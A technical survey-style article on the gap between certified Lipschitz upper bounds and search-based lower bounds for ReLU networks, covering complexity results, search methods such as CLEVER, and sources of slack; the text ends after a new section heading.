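# The gap between certified Lipschitz upper bounds and attainable lower bounds in neural networks

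## Upper bounds, lower bounds and what the gap between them measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by one unit never moves the output by more than three. For a neural network, the constant measures worst-case sensitivity. Researchers use it to prove that small disturbances cannot change a classifier's answer, and to derive theoretical bounds on how well a network will perform on unseen data.

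Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant of most networks, so people bound it from above and below. A certified upper bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the constant. A found lower bound is the steepest slope that a search has found among the inputs, so the constant is at least that large. The two bounds are often far apart, and it is rarely obvious which one is loose.

The gap matters because robustness certificates divide by the upper bound. If a classifier's top score leads the runner-up by $m$, and that lead can change by at most $U$ per unit of input change, then no disturbance smaller than $m/U$ can change the predicted class. An upper bound ten times too large makes this certified radius ten times smaller without changing the network's actual robustness.

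### The constant, its norms and its region

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define the constant for any way of measuring the input change (a norm $\alpha$) and any way of measuring the output change (a norm $\beta$):

$$L(f)=\sup_{x\neq y}\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|_\beta}{\|x-y\|_\alpha}.$$

Most papers measure both input and output changes with the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length. The main alternatives are the $\ell_1$ norm, which sums the absolute changes in all coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which takes the largest. The $\ell_\infty$ norm suits threats such as an attack that may change every pixel slightly.

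The choice of norm can greatly change the Lipschitz constant. Take a function that adds up the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its constant is 784 if $\ell_\infty$ measures the input change, 28 if $\ell_2$ does, and 1 if $\ell_1$ does. A bound in one norm can be converted into a valid bound in another, but the result can be loose. Jordan and Dimakis multiply a Euclidean bound by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, to make it valid for $\ell_\infty$. On MNIST that factor is 28. If a function depends on only one pixel, its constant is the same in both norms, so the conversion makes the bound 28 times looser.

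The region of inputs matters as much. The global constant covers all inputs, while a local constant covers a bounded region, such as a small ball around one image. A local constant can never exceed the global one and may be far smaller. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives an extreme example for fully connected networks with 128 neurons per layer, where a quickly computed upper bound for the entire input region is $3.07\times10^{10}$ and the slope at the region's centre is 0.0015. The ratio is about twenty trillion, but it is a poor measure of how loose the bound is, because the network may be much steeper elsewhere in the region.

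### From pairs of points to slopes

The definition compares all pairs of points, which is awkward to search. A theorem of Rademacher gives a way out: a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, use it to rewrite the constant as

$$L(f)=\sup_x\|J_f(x)\|,$$

where $J_f(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at $x$. Its norm is the local slope, the largest stretch that the function applies to tiny changes around $x$. To see why the equality holds, walk in a straight line from $x$ to $y$. The output changes at each step by at most the steepest slope times the length of the step, so the total change cannot exceed the steepest slope times the whole distance. The line has to stay inside the region for this to work, which is why Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan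 (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, attach the condition that the domain be convex.

Many networks have kinks where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis handle these with Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which at a kink consists of all the limits of nearby Jacobians together with their weighted averages. They prove that the equality still holds for every Lipschitz function.

Software can still return the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the neural network library PyTorch returns 2 at $x=0$ because it sets the derivative of $\max(0,x)$ at zero to 0. Treating that 2 as an attained slope would give a "lower bound" above the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost every choice of weights and biases avoids the problem, so in practice it mainly affects hand-built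 examples.

### ReLU networks and the layer-product bound

The kinked function in that example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(0,t)$, is the rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is 0 or 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network alternates linear layers with ReLU layers. Each linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $M_k$ and adds a fixed bias vector, and each ReLU layer applies ReLU to every coordinate.

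In Euclidean length, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm $\|M_k\|_2$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The biases drop out, since they shift both points equally. If one function stretches by at most $a$ and the next by at most $b$, the two in sequence stretch by at most $ab$. Apply this rule through all $K$ layers, with the ReLUs contributing factors of 1, and the result is the layer-product bound:

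$$L(f)\le\prod_{k=1}^{K}\|M_k\|_2 .$$

The multiplicative bound requires one spectral norm per layer, which a standard iterative method computes quickly even for large convolutions. Scaman and Virmaux trace the formula to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and call their generalisation to arbitrary computation graphs AutoLip. Other papers call the bound the naive bound. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it the trivial bound and starts from the intuition that it is loose when the weights are unconstrained during training.

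### Why exact computation is out of reach

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off gives a linear map with a single Jacobian, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm among finitely many pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, put the number of pieces on the order of $n^{(K-1)d}$ for a network with $K$ layers, at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $d$ inputs. For two layers, 20 neurons and two inputs, that is about 400 pieces, which a laptop can check immediately, but checking every piece is infeasible for images because $d$ is far larger.

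The difficulty is already there in a network that does nothing except add up ReLUs, $f(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$. Its gradient at $x$ is the sum of those vectors $w_i$ whose ReLU is on. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, derive from this that

$$L(f)=\max_{\sigma\in\{0,1\}^n}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i w_i\Big\|_q ,$$

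where $q$ marks the dual of the input norm ($\ell_2$ is its own dual, while $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are each other's). In words: pick the subset of the vectors whose sum is longest. With 100 neurons there are $2^{100}$ subsets.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, which have two weight matrices with one layer of ReLUs between them. An efficient algorithm that avoided the enumeration would therefore also solve a huge family of problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. Their proof treats each ReLU as a switch and chooses the weights so that the squared slope is a convex quadratic function of the switch settings. Maximising such a function over a cube is known to be NP-hard. Froese and colleagues extended the hardness result from the Euclidean norm to every $\ell_p$ norm.

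The Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute even for restricted networks. The sum of ReLUs above is convex, so the input with the lowest output is easy to find, but Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, prove that deciding whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of such a network reaches a given threshold is NP-complete. Both they and Das and colleagues show, under standard assumptions, that the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. (Das and colleagues mention that an automated AI pipeline independently proved the Euclidean case.) By contrast, Froese and colleagues compute the $\ell_1$ constant of convex networks in polynomial time. A deep ReLU network with only one input and one output can still divide the line into exponentially many pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic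 Programs* (2026) contains a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 for such networks.

Even a rough estimate of the Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute. Jordan and Dimakis show that for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor almost linear in the size of the network's description, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. Their construction turns a graph into a network with one input and one second-layer neuron per vertex. A second-layer neuron is active only when the input is close to $+1$ at its own vertex and close to $-1$ at every neighbouring vertex, so the neurons of two adjacent vertices can never be active together. Each active neuron adds at most 1 to the $\ell_1$ norm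 of the gradient, and at a suitable input each adds exactly 1. The Lipschitz constant therefore equals the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, which is among the hardest quantities to approximate.

For networks with three weight matrices, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a fixed factor, however large, is NP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network ever produces a positive output is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues explain how the approximation result follows if one more ReLU is applied to the output. If the original network's output is never positive, the new network outputs zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant is positive. An algorithm that approximated the constant to within any guaranteed factor could distinguish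 these cases and so solve the original NP-hard problem.

If a fast method for upper bounds and a fast search for steep points always gave results within a factor of a thousand of each other, together they would approximate the Lipschitz constant to within that factor, which no fast algorithm can do unless P = NP. The same holds for any other factor, so if P ≠ NP, every pair of fast methods leaves arbitrarily wide gaps on some networks. However, the networks used in the proofs encode graphs and logic puzzles, and the proofs don't establish that a network trained to read digits resembles them, so whether ordinary networks have wide gaps has to be measured.

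Lower bounds are also easier to check than upper bounds. A single point and the slope there prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least as large as that slope, and anyone can verify this in one pass. Jordan and Dimakis note that checking whether a proposed number is an upper bound is coNP-complete, so in general there is probably no comparably short proof.

### Slack and shortfall

Write $U$ for the certified upper bound, $L$ for the Lipschitz constant and $S$ for the steepest slope found, all in the same norms and over the same region. The gap ratio is $U/S$, and it splits into two factors:

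$$\frac{U}{S}=\frac{U}{L}\times\frac{L}{S}.$$

The slack $U/L$ is the factor by which the certified bound exceeds the true constant, and the shortfall $L/S$ is the factor by which the true constant exceeds the largest value the search found. Neither factor can be less than 1, so a gap ratio $U/S$ of 1.05 proves that both bounds are within five per cent of the true constant. A gap ratio of 50 doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each bound. The upper bound may be 50 times too high, it may be exact and the search may have missed the steep part of the function, or both bounds may be loose.

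Some papers report the same comparison upside down, as tightness: $S/U$, as a percentage. A gap ratio of 4 is a tightness of 25%.

When the true constant $L$ is known, papers tend to give relative errors instead. An upper bound with error $+e$ equals $(1+e)L$, and a lower bound with error $-e$ equals $(1-e)L$. In one experiment on small MNIST networks, Jordan and Dimakis report $+113.92\%$ for LipSDP, the standard method based on semidefinite programming (convex optimisation over matrices), and $-41.96\%$ for the steepest gradient among randomly chosen points. The upper bound is thus 2.14 times the true constant, which is the slack, and the lower bound is 0.58 times the true constant, which gives a shortfall of $1/0.58$, or 1.72. The gap ratio is 3.69 and the tightness is 27%. A good part of this gap comes from the random search failing to find steeper points.

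Percentage errors make a lower bound from a weak search look more accurate than a certified upper bound that is off by the same factor. An upper bound ten times too high has an error of $+900\%$, while a lower bound ten times too low has an error of $-90\%$, and no lower bound can have an error worse than $-100\%$.

### Two networks small enough to work by hand

Consider first a ramp with one input and two ReLUs:

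$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01).$$

The network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.01)$ is 0 for negative $x$, rises with slope 1 until $x=0.01$, and stays at 0.01 after that, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are the column $(1,1)$ and the row $(1,-1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the layer-product bound is 2.

LipSDP, which knows only that each ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, does better. Let the input change by $\Delta$ and the two ReLU outputs by $a$ and $b$. The slope condition means that $a(\Delta-a)\ge0$ and $b(\Delta-b)\ge0$. Now

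$$\Delta^2-(a-b)^2=(\Delta-a-b)^2+2a(\Delta-a)+2b(\Delta-b),$$

and no term on the right is negative. The output change $a-b$ is therefore never larger than $\Delta$, which certifies a bound of 1, exactly the truth.

Here the search fails. If we draw 100 points uniformly from $[-5,5]$ and compute the slope at each, all 100 miss the steep piece with probability $0.999^{100}$, about 90%, because it fills only one thousandth of the interval. When they all miss, the steepest slope found is 0. We would need roughly 3,000 points for a 95% chance of hitting the steep piece at least once. Comparing the outputs at neighbouring sample points, instead of taking slopes, would reveal that the function rises. But the rise is 0.01 over a spacing of typically 0.1 or 0.2, so the estimate would still be ten or twenty times too low.

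The other network is the identity function in disguise:

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x.$$

Every sampled slope is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant, so the shortfall is zero. The layer product is again $\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$, and this time LipSDP also gives 2. The slope of $g$ is $s_1+s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs, and this sum can reach 2 if each slope can take any value from 0 to 1. One ReLU switches off where the other switches on, but a method that treats the two slopes as independent doesn't account for this.

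An upper bound of 2 can be tight even when the largest slope found is 1. Shifting one bias by 0.01 gives $h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.01)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which has slope 2 between $-0.01$ and 0, where both ReLUs are active, and slope 1 elsewhere.

| Network | Lipschitz constant | Layer product | LipSDP | Steepest of 100 random slopes, about 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ramp, $f$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
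| identity, $g$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| shifted identity, $h$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The layer product and LipSDP use the weights and ignore the biases, so they give $g$ and $h$ the same upper bound, which must be at least 2 to be valid for both. The random search usually returns the same lower bound for both networks too. When it does, both have a gap ratio of 2, which is entirely slack for $g$ and entirely shortfall for $h$.

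## How steep points are found, and how many are missed

Every lower bound found by search comes from measuring slopes at a set of points, and search methods differ mainly in how they choose those points. The random search on the ramp missed the steep piece about nine times in ten. An image classifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs instead of one, which makes steep regions much easier to miss, so most researchers start the search from real data.

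### Slopes between pairs and at single points

The most direct search takes the quotient from the definition of the Lipschitz constant, computes it for many pairs of inputs and keeps the largest value:

$$Q(x,y)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

The result is a valid lower bound, but it tends to be low. Two images from a dataset are usually far apart, so the quotient averages the slope over long stretches where the network's output barely changes.

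The direction between the points matters as well. The linear function $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with 784 inputs has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|$, but a pair attains it only if $x-y$ is parallel to $w$. For a random direction, the quotient is typically about $\|w\|/\sqrt{784}=\|w\|/28$. The Jacobian norm is the largest slope over all directions. For this function it equals $\|w\|$ at every point, so a single evaluation gives the exact constant.

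Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the two searches on the same data. They trained a ReLU network on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 training signals with 40 numbers each. At the start of training, the largest Jacobian norm over the training points was 0.369 and the largest quotient between pairs of them was 0.165. After 50,000 passes through the data, the figures were 19.39 and 8.84. The number of quotients in the pair search grows with the square of the dataset's size, yet in this single run the largest quotient was less than half the largest Jacobian norm.

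Attacks on classifiers give another check on pair slopes. Suppose the predicted class leads a rival by $m$, and an attacker finds a change of length $d$ that puts the rival level or ahead. The lead has fallen by at least $m$ over a distance $d$, so the lead's Lipschitz constant is at least $m/d$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used attacks to test an older method that extrapolates from pair slopes. For a convolutional network on MNIST and a randomly chosen rival class, the method's slope estimates implied that an attacker would need an average change of at least 9.6 in Euclidean length, but a standard attack needed an average of only 2.0. The slope estimate was therefore nearly five times too low on at least some images.

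A search can also draw random inputs instead of using data. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, tested this with pair quotients on networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant. The search got worse as the input dimension grew, regardless of network depth. In these networks, the greatest stretch lies along a single half-line from the origin, and random pairs in high dimensions rarely line up with it.

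Random points work much better on untrained networks. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that, when the weights are random and input changes are measured in an $\ell_p$ norm with $p$ between 2 and infinity, the size of the gradient at one fixed nonzero input is of the same order as an upper bound over all inputs, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem no longer applies once training has changed the weights.

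### Climbing towards steeper places

The obvious improvement is to start at some input and move it to increase the slope. Ordinary gradient ascent can't do this on a ReLU network, because the Jacobian is constant on each linear piece and the derivative of its norm is therefore zero. The norm jumps at the border of the piece, but nothing inside the piece indicates where the border is or whether the norm increases there. Weng and colleagues prove that for a network with one hidden layer of $U$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the slope takes at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{U}{i}$ different values, which is seven for three neurons and two inputs.

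One way to get past regions where the Jacobian norm is constant is to replace ReLU with a smoother activation. Piat and colleagues used ELU, whose slope changes gradually for negative inputs, to search for points with a large Jacobian norm. Another way is to use a search that needs no derivatives, such as simulated annealing. It proposes small random moves and accepts every move to a steeper point. It also accepts some moves to less steep points, but less often as the search goes on. It can therefore leave a region of constant norm, but its moves within one are random because every point there is equally steep.

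Ascent on the quotient of a pair keeps both ReLU and derivatives. Take a network with one output and a pair with $f(x)>f(y)$. Write $r$ for the distance between the points and $u$ for the unit vector pointing from $y$ to $x$. Differentiating the quotient gives

$$\nabla_x Q=\frac{\nabla f(x)-Q\,u}{r},\qquad \nabla_y Q=\frac{Q\,u-\nabla f(y)}{r}.$$

These are usually nonzero even when both points sit in the middle of terraces, because they compare the slope at each end with the average slope between the ends. If the output at $x$ rises along $u$ more steeply than $Q$, $x$ moves outwards and the average includes more of the steep part. If the output rises less steeply than $Q$, $x$ moves inwards and the average excludes the flatter part. Any component of the gradient perpendicular to $u$ turns the pair towards the direction in which the output rises fastest.

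On the ramp, a pair that starts at $-1$ and $1$ has outputs that differ by 0.01 over a distance of 2, so $Q=0.005$. The ramp is flat at both points, so both move inwards. If the steps are small enough, they stop once the ramp is steep everywhere between them, where $Q=1$, the true constant. The shifted identity $h$, which has slope 2 on a narrow piece and slope 1 elsewhere, gives $Q=1.005$ from the same start. This is slightly more than the slope at either point, so the points move into the narrow piece, where $Q=2$. The plain identity $g$ gives $Q=1$, and the points don't move. The pair search therefore gives different results for $g$ and $h$, although they have the same layer product and the same LipSDP bound.

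The result still depends on the starting points. If a pair starts at 2 and 3 on the ramp, the outputs are equal, so the quotient and its gradient are zero and the pair does not move. Rounding error can also make the computed quotient exceed the true slope when the two points are very close, because the error in $f(x)-f(y)$ is divided by a tiny distance. A simple check is to compute the Jacobian norm inside the piece where the search ended.

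Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, start this kind of search from 100 random pairs of test images, take 7,500 steps from each pair with the Adam optimiser, and report the largest quotient found. They measure the predicted class's lead over a rival class, because robustness certificates depend on it. This affects comparisons with papers that measure the whole output vector, since a difference of two outputs can change up to $\sqrt2$ times as fast as that vector. For local constants, they take 5,000 steps and pull both points back into a ball around a test image after each step.

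Leino and colleagues trained an MNIST network to have a small layer product. On this network, the search reached 83% of the certified upper bound, so it found at least 83% of the true constant. The percentages were lower on datasets with larger images. Leino and colleagues note that the search becomes harder as the input dimension grows, so part of the wider gap may come from a weak search.

### Estimates that are not bounds

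All the searches described so far report only slopes they found. CLEVER, a method from Weng and colleagues, instead uses a sample of slopes to predict the steepest slope the sample missed.

It works around one image at a time. Let $g$ be the lead of the predicted class over a chosen rival. CLEVER draws 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, computes the norm of the gradient of $g$ at each, and keeps the largest. In the experiments the ball has radius 5 and there are 500 such batches, so 512,000 points yield 500 maxima. A theorem from extreme value theory restricts the possible shapes of such maxima. If the distribution of the maximum of a growing sample settles down at all after rescaling, it belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has an upper limit $a$:

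$$P(Y\le y)=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right]\quad\text{for } y<a .$$

CLEVER fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and uses $a$ as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant in the ball. Its robustness score is the lead at the image divided by $a$, capped at the ball's radius.

The fitted $a$ can't lie below the largest sampled slope, because the fitted distribution would then exclude a sampled value. The method therefore only extrapolates upwards. If the sample already includes the steepest slope in the ball, any extrapolation overshoots the true constant. If the sample missed a narrow steep region, $a$ can still be too low. So $a$ is neither a certified upper bound nor a found lower bound.

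Weng and colleagues support the fit with a statistical test, which fails to reject the reverse Weibull shape for 93% to 100% of images, depending on the network. But the test uses only the sampled slopes, so it cannot detect steep slopes in regions that no sample point reached. The theory also suits ReLU networks badly because their slopes take finitely many values. With large enough batches, every maximum would be the same number and there would be no curve to fit. CLEVER also samples very few points close to the image, because half of the points drawn uniformly from a ball in 784 dimensions lie in the outermost 0.1% of the radius.

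Weng and colleagues' own attacks show that some of their estimates are too low. When an attack changes the class at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score, the average slope along the way must exceed the estimate $a$. They tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For Inception-v3, a Euclidean attack changed the class at a distance below the score on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so on at most 4%.

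Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and builds a network on which CLEVER can be made to fail arbitrarily badly. He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary classifier, rounding each pixel value to one of 255 levels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER requires a Lipschitz function, and a staircase with jumps isn't one, so he replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a fraction $\delta$ of the step. The slope of a ramp is $1/\delta$. As $\delta$ shrinks, the staircase's Lipschitz constant grows without limit, while the chance that a fixed number of samples hits any ramp falls to zero. Each sample of a 784-pixel image has 784 chances to hit a ramp, so $\delta$ has to be well below 1/784, but an adversary can choose it that small. The classifier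 works as before, apart from the coarser pixel values.

Goodfellow also points to accidental versions, such as sigmoid units so saturated that the computer rounds their gradient to zero. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies to this kind of objection. CLEVER uses the raw class scores, before they are converted into probabilities, so saturation in that conversion can't hide the gradient, and its many random samples are likely to escape a small region with misleading gradients. The paper acknowledges that non-differentiable layers remain a concern. Its arguments also don't cover narrow ramps spread over the entire input space. A pair search would have a better chance on the staircase, because the difference in output between two points several levels apart includes the rise even when both points are on flat steps.

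A more recent method, *HiQ-Lip* (2025), searches over patterns of active neurons instead of inputs. It looks for the largest gradient norm when each ReLU can be on or off independently of the others. The exact maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the pattern that attains it may not occur at any input, as with the identity network $g$. A steep pattern is therefore not a found lower bound until someone finds an input that produces it. If the search stops short of the maximum, its result isn't a certified upper bound either. Piat and colleagues call such numbers "false" bounds and warn against comparing them with real ones.

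### How much a search over the data misses

Most published gap ratios use the largest Jacobian norm over a dataset as the lower bound, and Khromov and Singh have tested that choice in several ways. They define the effective Lipschitz constant as the steepest slope over the region where the data lie and its neighbourhood. This constant is at least the steepest slope at the training points and at most the Lipschitz constant over all inputs. They claim that the steepest slope at the training points is a reliable guide to the effective constant.

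Khromov and Singh's toy classifier is small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. It has two inputs, three classes and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They drew 15 points per class from overlapping bell-shaped distributions and trained the network until it classified all 45 correctly. They then computed the slope at a million grid points in the square $[-5,5]^2$.

| How the number was obtained | Value |
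|---|---|
| Steepest slope at the 45 training points | 135.8 |
| Steepest slope at a million grid points | 144.2 |
| Layer-product bound | 389.1 |

The steepest slope found at the training points is 94% of the steepest slope on the grid, and the layer product is 2.7 times the grid maximum. Khromov and Singh explain that the training points do well because the output changes fastest near the boundary between classes, which in this example runs close to the training points.

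A grid over the larger square $[-10,10]^2$ gave the same value to three decimals, 144.194. This agreement may be automatic, because Khromov and Singh describe their fully connected networks as having no biases. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so the slope is the same along any ray from the origin. If the toy classifier follows that description, the larger grid mostly measured the same slopes again, and the search was over a circle of directions instead of a plane. In that case, 144.2 is very likely close to the true constant over all inputs, but the search was also much easier than one in hundreds of dimensions. A grid with only two values per pixel would need $2^{784}$ points for an MNIST image, a number with 237 digits.

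For larger networks, Khromov and Singh could only enlarge the sample of points. On MNIST1D, they combined the 4,000 training points and 1,000 test points with a million weighted averages, each of two training points or two test points. The steepest slope over this larger set was still much closer to the steepest slope over the training points alone than to the layer product.

ImageNet is harder because each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing one for every training image takes almost as much computation as training the network. They did it once, for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and then worked out what a smaller sample would have found. The steepest slope across the full training set was about 279.

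| Images sampled | Steepest slope, average over 1,000 draws | Shortfall from the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 20.9% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 15.7% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 10.5% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 5.9% |

Each doubling adds 13 or 14 to the slope. The percentages measure the gap to the slope at the steepest training image. That slope is only a lower bound, and a larger collection of similar photographs would probably contain steeper ones.

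They next took the 1,000 steepest ImageNet images and computed slopes at the midpoints of all pairs. The distribution of slopes was higher than for the whole training set, but by less than a factor of 2. For ResNet50, a larger relative of this network, the layer product exceeds the found slope by about forty orders of magnitude, so a factor of 2 is negligible there. It would matter a great deal for a method with a claimed gap ratio of 2 or 3.

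Adversarial images made even less difference. Khromov and Singh attacked six convolutional networks of different widths, all trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, by changing images by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. The steepest slope over the attacked images ranged from 6% below to 4% above the steepest slope over the originals, and it fell for three of the six networks. Adding random noise to MNIST1D inputs didn't change the result much either.

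### Places that no sample visits

These checks are limited because none of them searches for steep points. The mixtures and the noise sample points without regard to slope. The attack follows a gradient, but its objective is misclassification, which can happen where the slope is only moderate. Pair ascent from the same images would be a much harder test of how complete the dataset search is.

Leino and colleagues' results suggest that such a test could change the conclusion. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, their unrestricted pair search found a lower bound of about 140. When they confined the search to balls of radius 1.58 around individual test images, the average was 17. An average over images is naturally lower than a maximum over runs, so the factor of eight overstates the difference in steepness between regions near the data and regions elsewhere. But the unrestricted search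 could move away from the data, and a sample of real images and their mixtures can't show how steep the network is there.

Even a large random sample can miss steep regions in high dimensions. If a million independent random points turn up no slope above some value, then with 95% confidence the steeper places fill less than about three millionths of the sampled region. That bound is useful in two dimensions, but in 784 dimensions a ball with half the radius of another has only $2^{-784}$ of its volume, so a steep region can span much of the sampled region's width and still have practically no chance of containing a random point. An attacker could still reach it by following gradients instead of sampling at random.

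Khromov and Singh's conclusion is therefore reasonable for their purpose of tracking how networks behave near their data during training. Their checks also make it very implausible that missed steep points near the data account for most of a gap of forty orders of magnitude. A certificate, however, needs a bound that holds at every point it covers, even if it covers only one small ball. If it uses a single constant for all inputs, that constant must also hold for inputs that resemble no image. In the toy example, treating the 135.8 found on the training points as an upper bound and dividing a classifier's lead by it would give a radius 6% larger than the slope of 144.2 allows.

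## Mathematical results on where the slack comes from

Slack in the layer product is the obvious candidate for explaining a gap of forty orders of magnitude. Researchers have found four ways the product can exceed the true Lipschitz constant: layers may stretch in different directions, neurons may never switch on, biases may keep steep regions apart, and consecutive layers may have badly matched scales. Each has an example small enough to check by hand.

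### Layers that stretch in different directions

The weight matrix of layer $k$ stretches some unit vector $v_k$ the most. It maps $v_k$ to $s_ku_k$, where $u_k$ is also a unit vector and $s_k$ is the matrix's spectral norm. The next layer stretches a change by the full factor $s_{k+1}$ only if the change lies along $v_{k+1}$. As Scaman and Virmaux point out, the product of the spectral norms therefore equals the true Lipschitz constant only if every layer of ReLUs maps $u_k$ onto $v_{k+1}$.

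ReLUs can do little to help. For a small change, each ReLU multiplies its coordinate by its slope $\sigma_i$, which is 0 or 1. A layer of ReLUs can delete coordinates, but deleting a nonzero coordinate shortens the vector, so the full length survives only if $u_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ already coincide up to sign. Otherwise the best alignment that $n$ ReLUs can achieve is

$$a_k=\max_{\sigma\in[0,1]^n}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,u_{k,i}\,v_{k+1,i}\Big|,$$

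which is less than 1. On the ramp, the directions are $u_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $v_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The best choice is to keep one neuron and drop the other, which gives $a_1=1/2$. Multiplying the layer product of 2 by this alignment gives 1, the true constant, so misalignment explains all of the ramp's slack. It explains none of the slack of the disguised identity $g$, where the two directions coincide.

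Scaman and Virmaux prove that if $u$ and $v$ are independent random directions, the best alignment tends to $1/\pi$ as the number of neurons grows. To draw the directions, fill two vectors $U$ and $V$ with independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide each by its length. The best slopes keep the coordinates where $U_iV_i$ is positive and drop the rest, or the other way round if the negative products add up to more. For large $n$ the two sums are nearly equal in size, so

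$$a\approx\frac{\frac1n\sum_i(U_iV_i)^+}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_iU_i^2}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_iV_i^2}},\qquad t^+=\max(0,t).$$

By the law of large numbers, both square roots tend to 1 and the numerator tends to its expectation. The product of two independent Gaussians is symmetric about zero, so its positive part has half the mean of its absolute value:

$$\mathbb E\big[(U_iV_i)^+\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|U_i|\,\mathbb E|V_i|=\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}=\frac1\pi .$$

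Even the most favourable pattern of active neurons thus passes on only 32% of the stretch. When every ReLU is on, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving a sum of magnitude about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 for 100 neurons.

A network with five weight matrices has four layers of ReLUs, so random directions would cost a factor of $\pi^4$, about 97. This figure assumes that each matrix has a dominant singular value, meaning that it stretches its top direction far more than any perpendicular one. Otherwise a change that misses the top direction still gets a large stretch from the others. Let $r_k$ be the second-largest singular value of layer $k$ divided by the largest. Scaman and Virmaux state their theorem for SeqLip, a tighter upper bound that picks the worst slopes for each ReLU layer separately:

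$$\text{SeqLip}\le\text{layer product}\times\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\sqrt{(1-r_k-r_{k+1})\,a_k^2+r_k+r_{k+1}+r_kr_{k+1}}\,.$$

The true constant can't exceed SeqLip, so the formula also gives a minimum slack for the layer product. With five layers and every $a_k=1/\pi$, the minimum is a factor of 97 if the ratios $r_k$ are all zero, 12 if they are all 0.1, and 1.9 if they are all 0.3. If they are all above about 0.41, the formula no longer guarantees any slack.

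Scaman and Virmaux checked the prediction on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer and random singular vectors. Each layer had a top singular value of 1 and all others equal to $r$, so the layer product was 1 at every depth. SeqLip fell with depth, at close to the predicted rate when $r$ was small. In trained layers, the singular vectors are not independent, and the second singular value may be nearly as large as the first. On a trained ten-layer convolutional network for MNIST, SeqLip was about 5 times lower than the layer product, whereas the predicted factor was $\pi^9$, or about 30,000.

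### Neurons that never switch on

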